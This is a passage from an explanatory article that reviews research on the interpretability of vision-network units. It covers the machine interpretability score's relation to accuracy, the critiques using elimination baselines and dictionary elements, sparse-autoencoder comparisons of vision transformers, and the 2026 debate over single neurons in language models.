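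More accurate models tend to have lower scores. The correlation with ImageNet accuracy is −0.54 (Pearson) and −0.59 (rank) in the paper's figure, but −0.5 and −0.55 in its text. The human comparison found no such relation with natural exemplars, but it covered only nine models. A correlation of −0.54 means that accuracy accounts for roughly 29 percent of the variation in scores between models, so exceptions are possible. The table shows some of the models that no other model beats on both accuracy and MIS.

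| Model | ImageNet accuracy (%) | Average MIS |
|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet | 69.2 | 0.908 |
| ResNet-34 | 73.0 | 0.904 |
| ResNet-50 with group normalization | 81.2 | 0.901 |
| EVA-02 small | 85.7 | 0.890 |
| CAFormer-B36 | 88.1 | 0.864 |

The ResNet-50 in the table is 12 points more accurate than GoogLeNet, but its interpretability score is less than one point lower. Any trade-off between accuracy and interpretability is slight over most of this range and becomes steeper only among the most accurate models.

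### Why accuracy is not scale

Accuracy depends on the training recipe, the architecture and the data as well as on scale, so its negative correlation with the score does not prove that scale makes units harder to understand. The 835 models include many versions of ResNet-50 that have about the same number of parameters and differ mainly in how they were trained. Zimmermann and colleagues compare the models' scores with accuracy and with input resolution, which had no visible effect, but not with the number of parameters or the amount of training data. Many of the models are also closely related, so they provide much less independent evidence than 835 unrelated models would.

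Their training experiment separates accuracy from scale more clearly, because the network and dataset stayed the same size throughout. They trained one ResNet-50 on ImageNet for 100 epochs, or passes through the data, and computed the MIS after each one. The untrained network already scored above chance, apparently because many of its units depend on colour. During the first epoch the average MIS rose to about 0.93, with the largest gains in the later layers. It then declined for the rest of training while accuracy continued to improve.

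Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel suggest that the network first learns simple features, such as colours and basic shapes, because these quickly improve its guesses. A blue picture, for example, is more likely to show a fish. Later the network replaces them with more complex features that people find harder to recognize. This explanation fits the pictures for some of the units whose scores fell the most, though the researchers did not test it further. If it is right, a lower score may partly reflect what a unit has learned to detect, and a unit that cleanly represents a complex feature could still score poorly.

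### Width and depth of layers

To examine the argument from superposition, Zimmermann and colleagues compared each layer's average MIS with its width (number of units) relative to other layers of the same type in the same network. For convolutional and linear layers, they sorted the layers by width into five groups and found a Pearson correlation of 0.94 between the groups' average widths and scores. They take this as a hint that widening layers, rather than adding more of them, could make a model more interpretable.

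Most of that correlation comes from the grouping. Averaging over thousands of layers removes nearly all the variation within a group, and five averages that rise fairly steadily will always correlate strongly. Among individual layers, the correlation is only 0.26, so width accounts for about 7 percent of the variation. Among batch normalization layers, which rescale the output of other layers, the correlation is 0.06.

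Even the weak relation may not be due to width, since wider layers often sit later in a network and the score also varies with depth. The score starts high, falls over the first fifth of the network, rises steadily and drops again in the last tenth. The human comparison covered too few units per layer to detect such a curve. Comparing the wide and narrow layers of one network also doesn't show the effect of widening the whole network. The human comparison of WideResNet-50 with ResNet-50 tested that more directly and showed no gain.

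### Limits inherited from the human test

With 70 million units, chance in the choice of units is no longer a serious source of error, as it was in the nine-model comparison. But adding units does not remove errors in the measure itself. If DreamSim misjudges the kind of images that some architecture's units respond to, the average score for that architecture will be wrong.

The MIS also has the limits of the test it imitates. It normally uses extreme queries, and a high score does not show which feature the unit responds to. Zimmermann and colleagues recomputed every model's scores with queries from the 2nd and 98th percentiles, but they did not analyse how the ranking changed. They fitted and checked the score only against people's answers in this test, so agreement with those answers cannot show that the test measures understanding.

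These limits matter most if people start training networks to score well. Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel open their paper by remarking that "whatever we can measure at scale, we can optimize", and they hope for a version of the MIS that training could optimize directly. In an appendix they warn that such training could produce models that score very well but that people still cannot understand, and that mistaking such a model for a transparent one would be a safety risk.

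A network can have a high MIS without being useful. In their own training run, the ResNet-50 had a higher average after one epoch than any of the 835 finished models, even though it was still a poor classifier. A network trained to raise its MIS could do so by detecting only colours and simple shapes, or by responding to images that score as similar on DreamSim but look different to people. New human tests could catch the second problem but not the first, because people would find the simple units clear. Catching the first would require checking what the units contribute to the network's decisions.

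## Challenges to the test and to the choice of single units

In the human test, the weakly activating reference images can reveal the answer. If they all show corn and one of the query images also shows corn, a participant can pick the other query image without knowing what the unit responds to.

### Scores without informative references

In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin and colleagues measured how well people do on the test without understanding the unit. They repeated it on two of the nine models, ResNet-50 and ViT-B, but replaced the strongly activating references with images from the middle of the unit's ranking, around place 25,000 of 50,000. These images reveal almost nothing about the unit, so if people could succeed only by understanding it, they should have scored 50 percent. The 62 participants tested on ResNet-50 got 60.0 percent of 2,480 trials right, and the 46 tested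 on ViT-B got 53.6 percent of 1,840 right.

Colin and colleagues treat these figures as baselines and subtract them from the original scores, which reverses the order of the two models. They report that ViT-B scores 27 points above its baseline, though the difference between the rounded scores is 26.4.

| | ResNet-50 | ViT-B |
|---|---|---|
| Original score (%) | 83 | 80 |
| Baseline (%) | 60.0 | 53.6 |
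| Points above baseline | 23.0 | 26.4 |
| Gain as a share of the largest possible gain (%) | 57.5 | 56.9 |

Subtracting the baseline puts models with high baselines at a disadvantage, because they have less room to improve. ResNet-50 could have gained at most 40 points and ViT-B 46.4. Dividing each gain by the largest possible gain, as in the last row, leaves the two models practically tied. If recognition and elimination are independent, this row also gives the share of trials in which participants recognized the answer.

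The order of these two models was uncertain both before and after the correction. The original gap of three points was within the margin of error for a single pair, and the corrected gap of 3.4 points has a margin of error of about five points because the baselines add error.

The difference between the baselines matters more. It is 6.4 points, about twice its margin of error, and nobody has measured baselines for the other seven models. Since all nine models scored about 80 percent, baselines that vary this much could reorder most of the ranking. This most weakens the suggestion that modern models have become harder to understand. ViT-B, one of the two models behind that suggestion, may have scored lower partly because people could solve fewer of its trials by elimination.

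The finding that newer models are not much clearer than GoogLeNet is more robust. GoogLeNet outscored ViT-B, so for ViT-B to lead by 10 points after subtracting the baselines, GoogLeNet's baseline would have to exceed 63.6 percent. That is possible, but higher than both baselines measured so far.

The machine interpretability score probably has the same weakness, because its formula rewards a strongly activating query for looking unlike the weak references.

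### Dictionaries instead of units

Better scoring would not help if single units are the wrong thing to test. Zimmermann and colleagues acknowledge that their 2023 study assumes each feature has its own unit. They argue that looking at single units cannot be entirely misguided, because participants did better than chance. This result, they add, does not rule out other ways of encoding features. They also argue that their test closely resembles how researchers study networks in practice.

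The main alternative to single units is to learn a dictionary of directions from a layer's activations. A layer with p units turns each image into a vector a of p activations. Dictionary learning fits directions d₁, …, dₖ, called dictionary elements, such that a ≈ z₁d₁ + … + zₖdₖ, where most of the coefficients z are zero or close to it for any one image. Researchers can then rank images by an element's coefficient instead of a unit's activation and run the same human test. A direction can combine many units, so a feature spread over many units can still have its own element.

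A sparse autoencoder learns such a dictionary with a small neural network. Its encoder turns the activations into a longer list of coefficients, and its decoder rebuilds the activations from that list. Training reduces the reconstruction error while keeping only a few coefficients active at a time. In the TopK version, the encoder keeps the K largest coefficients and sets the rest to zero.

Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024), in *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*, compared units with dictionary elements in three experiments. Of the 481 participants they recruited, 392 passed the checks. Their dictionaries came from non-negative matrix factorization, which allows no negative numbers in the directions or the coefficients. This suits layers whose activations are never negative, whereas a sparse autoencoder can learn directions that such a layer could never produce.

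For each of 80 units per network, the researchers took the 300 images that activated it most and learned ten directions from the whole layer's activations on those images. They kept the one that was most often the strongest. Participants then did the matching task with either the unit or the direction kept for it. To check that the directions mattered to the network, the researchers estimated how sensitive its output was to each one. The directions mattered as much as the units in ResNet-50 and slightly more in VGG16, an older convolutional network.

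While running the first experiment, they noticed a form of the elimination problem in which participants can sort the queries by category when the strong and weak references show different kinds of things, such as vehicles and monkeys. They therefore chose weak references for the other two experiments from the same ImageNet categories as the strong ones, or from the nearest broader category where necessary.

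| Network | Categories matched | Units (% correct) | Dictionary elements (% correct) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | no | 78.8 | 83.5 |
| ResNet-50 | yes | 76.2 | 85.1 |
| VGG16 | yes | 77.1 | 81.5 |

People did significantly better with dictionary elements than with units in all three experiments. Matching the categories lowered the units' score by less than three points and did not lower the dictionary score at all. Sorting by category may therefore have helped little, but Colin and colleagues looked through the trials and judged that the control had only partly worked.

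The way the researchers chose the directions also limits the result. A direction that is often the strongest among a unit's top images represents the most common pattern in those images, which should be easier to spot than the full mixture. The experiments show that such a pattern usually exists and that people see it more easily than what the unit responds to. The researchers leave to future work the separate question of whether a typical element from a dictionary of the whole layer is clearer than a typical unit.

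*Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* supports the case against single units with a different method and network. It uses principal components, the directions along which activations vary most, to explain AlexNet, an early convolutional network. These explanations were more complete and easier to understand than explanations of single units.

### When the choice of units changes the ranking

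With single units, ResNet-50 and VGG16 scored about the same. With dictionary elements, ResNet-50 was 3.6 points ahead. Colin and colleagues explain this by how far each network spreads its features over its units. For a direction d in a layer of p units, they calculate

H = (√p − ‖d‖₁/‖d‖₂) / (√p − 1),

where ‖d‖₁ is the sum of the direction's entries (none of which is negative) and ‖d‖₂ is its length. H is 1 if the direction coincides with a single unit and 0 if it involves all units equally. The average was 0.40 for ResNet-50 and 0.45 for VGG16. ResNet-50's features are therefore less aligned with its units, and a test of single units should underestimate that network more.

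The explanation is plausible, but the advantage it is meant to explain is small. The reported p-value of 0.016 appears to come from a one-sided test, and a two-sided test would give about 0.03. A low H doesn't prove superposition, since perpendicular features rotated away from the units' axes would also produce a low H.

Still, the result exposes a gap in the 2023 argument. If larger networks spread their features over more units, the features could become clearer while single units stayed equally hard to understand. A comparison of two networks cannot establish whether this happens as models grow, but it does show that a ranking based on units need not hold for dictionary elements.

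The advantage of dictionaries may also depend on the network and layer. Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel applied their machine interpretability score to sparse autoencoders and found no clear gain over units in a GoogLeNet layer. In a ResNet-50 layer, the score rose from 0.854 to as much as 0.922. That is a large rise for this score, since the averages of their 835 models differ by only about 0.11. In the human experiments, accuracy with dictionary elements increased with depth in both networks, while accuracy with units showed no significant trend.

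### The renewed case for single neurons

In 2026 several researchers argued, mostly with evidence from language models, that the field had given up on single neurons too early. Arora, Wu and colleagues found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that a model's computations can be described as sparsely with neurons as with the features of sparse autoencoders. In October, Cammarata estimated in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that, if each neuron's positive and negative activations are counted separately, about 90 percent of neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job.

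Cammarata's essay also reports that the final layer of the original GoogLeNet, an image model, had almost no easily interpretable units, which Cammarata attributes to flaws in the architecture and not to superposition. After ordinary improvements to the architecture, with no change in size or data, 99 to 100 percent of the units in that layer were easy to interpret. Cammarata trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes and found all of them broadly understandable. Small versions had units for general concepts such as cars, while large ones had units for particular kinds of car.

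This is close to the experiment missing from the nine-model comparison, which would test a single design at many sizes. It suggests that size makes units more specific without making them much clearer or more confusing. But the judgments are Cammarata's own, and the essay is explicitly informal. They are also somewhat at odds with the earlier scores, which ranked the original GoogLeNet first among both the nine models and the 835. This may be because those scores average over many layers, or because people can match a unit's most extreme images without understanding the unit well enough to satisfy Cammarata.

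*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), published by Anthropic, examines both what activates language-model neurons and what they contribute to the output. In about 1 percent or fewer of the sampled cases, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once. One neuron responds to seemingly unrelated passages, one about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and one about the author of the fourth Gospel, but adds the name "John" in both. A test based on activating images could miss this kind of unity in a vision model, because participants see only what activates a unit.

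The case has limits even for language models. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, including Cammarata (2026), found that one model's predictions got only slightly worse when they switched off the weakest 92 percent of activations in its expert layers, but they accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, inneratom-ai (2026) compared 23 open models. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons for each token (a word or part of one), but more neurons in total. The largest Gemma 3 model needed about twenty times as many as the smallest. Even if each neuron is clear, an explanation of a larger model's prediction may still have to mention many more of them.

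### Six vision transformers on new tasks

For their new comparison, Colin and colleagues dropped the forced choice and the single units. They trained TopK sparse autoencoders on one late layer of each of six vision transformers. Two of these, ViT-S and the larger ViT-B, were trained on labelled images. The other four are foundation models, which are trained on broad data for many later uses. CLIP and SigLIP were trained on images with text, and DINOv2 and DINOv3 on images alone. The researchers picked 559 ImageNet photographs and, for each model, tested the three features that mattered most to its classification of each photograph.

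Participants saw a feature visualization, nine strongly activating photographs and heatmaps showing where the feature was active in them. To measure localizability, one group then clicked where they expected the feature to be active in a new photograph. Another group described the feature in their own words. Colin and colleagues scored these descriptions for agreement between participants and for plausibility, which they measured by using CLIP to test how well the words matched the relevant parts of the photographs.

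| Model | Localizability | Plausibility | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S (supervised) | 80.3 | 0.274 | 0.493 |
| ViT-B (supervised) | 86.0 | 0.273 | 0.519 |
| DINOv2 | 71.0 | 0.259 | 0.433 |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 0.260 | 0.458 |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 0.266 | 0.440 |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 0.253 | 0.443 |

All four foundation models scored below ViT-B, which is about the same size, on all three measures. The differences in plausibility look small because the measure has a narrow range, with a chance level of 0.19 and a maximum of about 0.35.

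The lead in localizability depends partly on the method used to produce the heatmaps. When the researchers scored the same clicks against heatmaps from another method, ViT-B's advantage over DINOv3 shrank from 6.4 points to 1.4, and ViT-S fell below both DINOv3 and CLIP. The choice of features may also favour the supervised models, because every tested feature mattered for sorting ImageNet photographs into labelled classes.

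Training a sparse autoencoder again can produce a different dictionary of features. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of mechanistic interpretability, lists this instability among the method's known failures. In the six models, between 50 and 84 percent of the features had a close match in a second dictionary. Restricting the scores to those features changed localizability by at most 3.3 points, and both supervised models still ranked highest, so instability does not explain the main result.

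Only ViT-S and ViT-B allow a comparison of size. ViT-B did better on localizability and agreement but not on plausibility. This hints that size may help people locate features, but it comes from one pair of models, and ViT-B's dictionary also had twice as many features.

Colin and colleagues found no significant correlation between interpretability and performance on three kinds of visual task, and they call the two largely orthogonal. With six models, however, a correlation must be stronger than about 0.81 in either direction to be significant. The correlations with performance on image classification and segmentation (labelling every pixel) were all negative, from −0.48 to −0.77. These results are consistent with no relation, but also with a considerable trade-off.

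The strongest predictor was locality, or how much a feature's activity is concentrated in a small part of the image. Across the six models, locality correlated at 0.91 with localizability, 0.99 with plausibility and 0.82 with agreement. But in the 2023 study, the local contrast of a unit's activation maps hardly predicted its score.

The two findings can both be true. The 2023 analysis compared units within each model, while the new one compares the averages of different models, and a relation between averages need not hold for individual features. The tasks also differ, because only the new one requires participants to click where a feature is active, and a diffuse feature has no obvious place to click.

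Part of the new correlation may also come from the scoring. The researchers measured plausibility on small crops around the point of strongest activity, and a crop captures a compact feature better than a diffuse one. Agreement, which does not use crops, had the weakest of the three correlations with locality, and it was only just significant (p = 0.048).

Models that rate broad similarity much as people do, for instance by rating two animals as more alike than an animal and a plant, also tended to have clearer features. This somewhat supports the original argument from human-like decisions. The correlations were about 0.85 on one dataset but weaker and not significant on another.

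### How other researchers use the 2023 result

NeurIPS selected the 2023 paper as a spotlight, a status given to a small share of accepted papers. Critics of the study also built on it, including Colin and colleagues, who began their dictionary experiments with its 80 ResNet-50 units and used its power analysis to decide how many participants they needed.

Colin and colleagues' summaries of the study's result are broader than what it measured. In the dictionary paper, they say it found that increasing model scale does not enhance interpretability. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, they cite it as evidence that scale alone does not guarantee interpretability, in a passage about features that sparse autoencoders had extracted from foundation models. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel did not test such features, and Colin and colleagues argue in both papers that results for single units can mislead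 when researchers compare models.

Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel conclude that better performance won't make models more interpretable by itself, which fits their data. They also conclude that researchers must explicitly design models to be interpretable. This goes beyond their data, because a change made for other reasons could also make units clearer. In their own experiment, training against adversarial images improved feature visualizations, and Cammarata's modifications to GoogLeNet were meant to help its deep layers learn.
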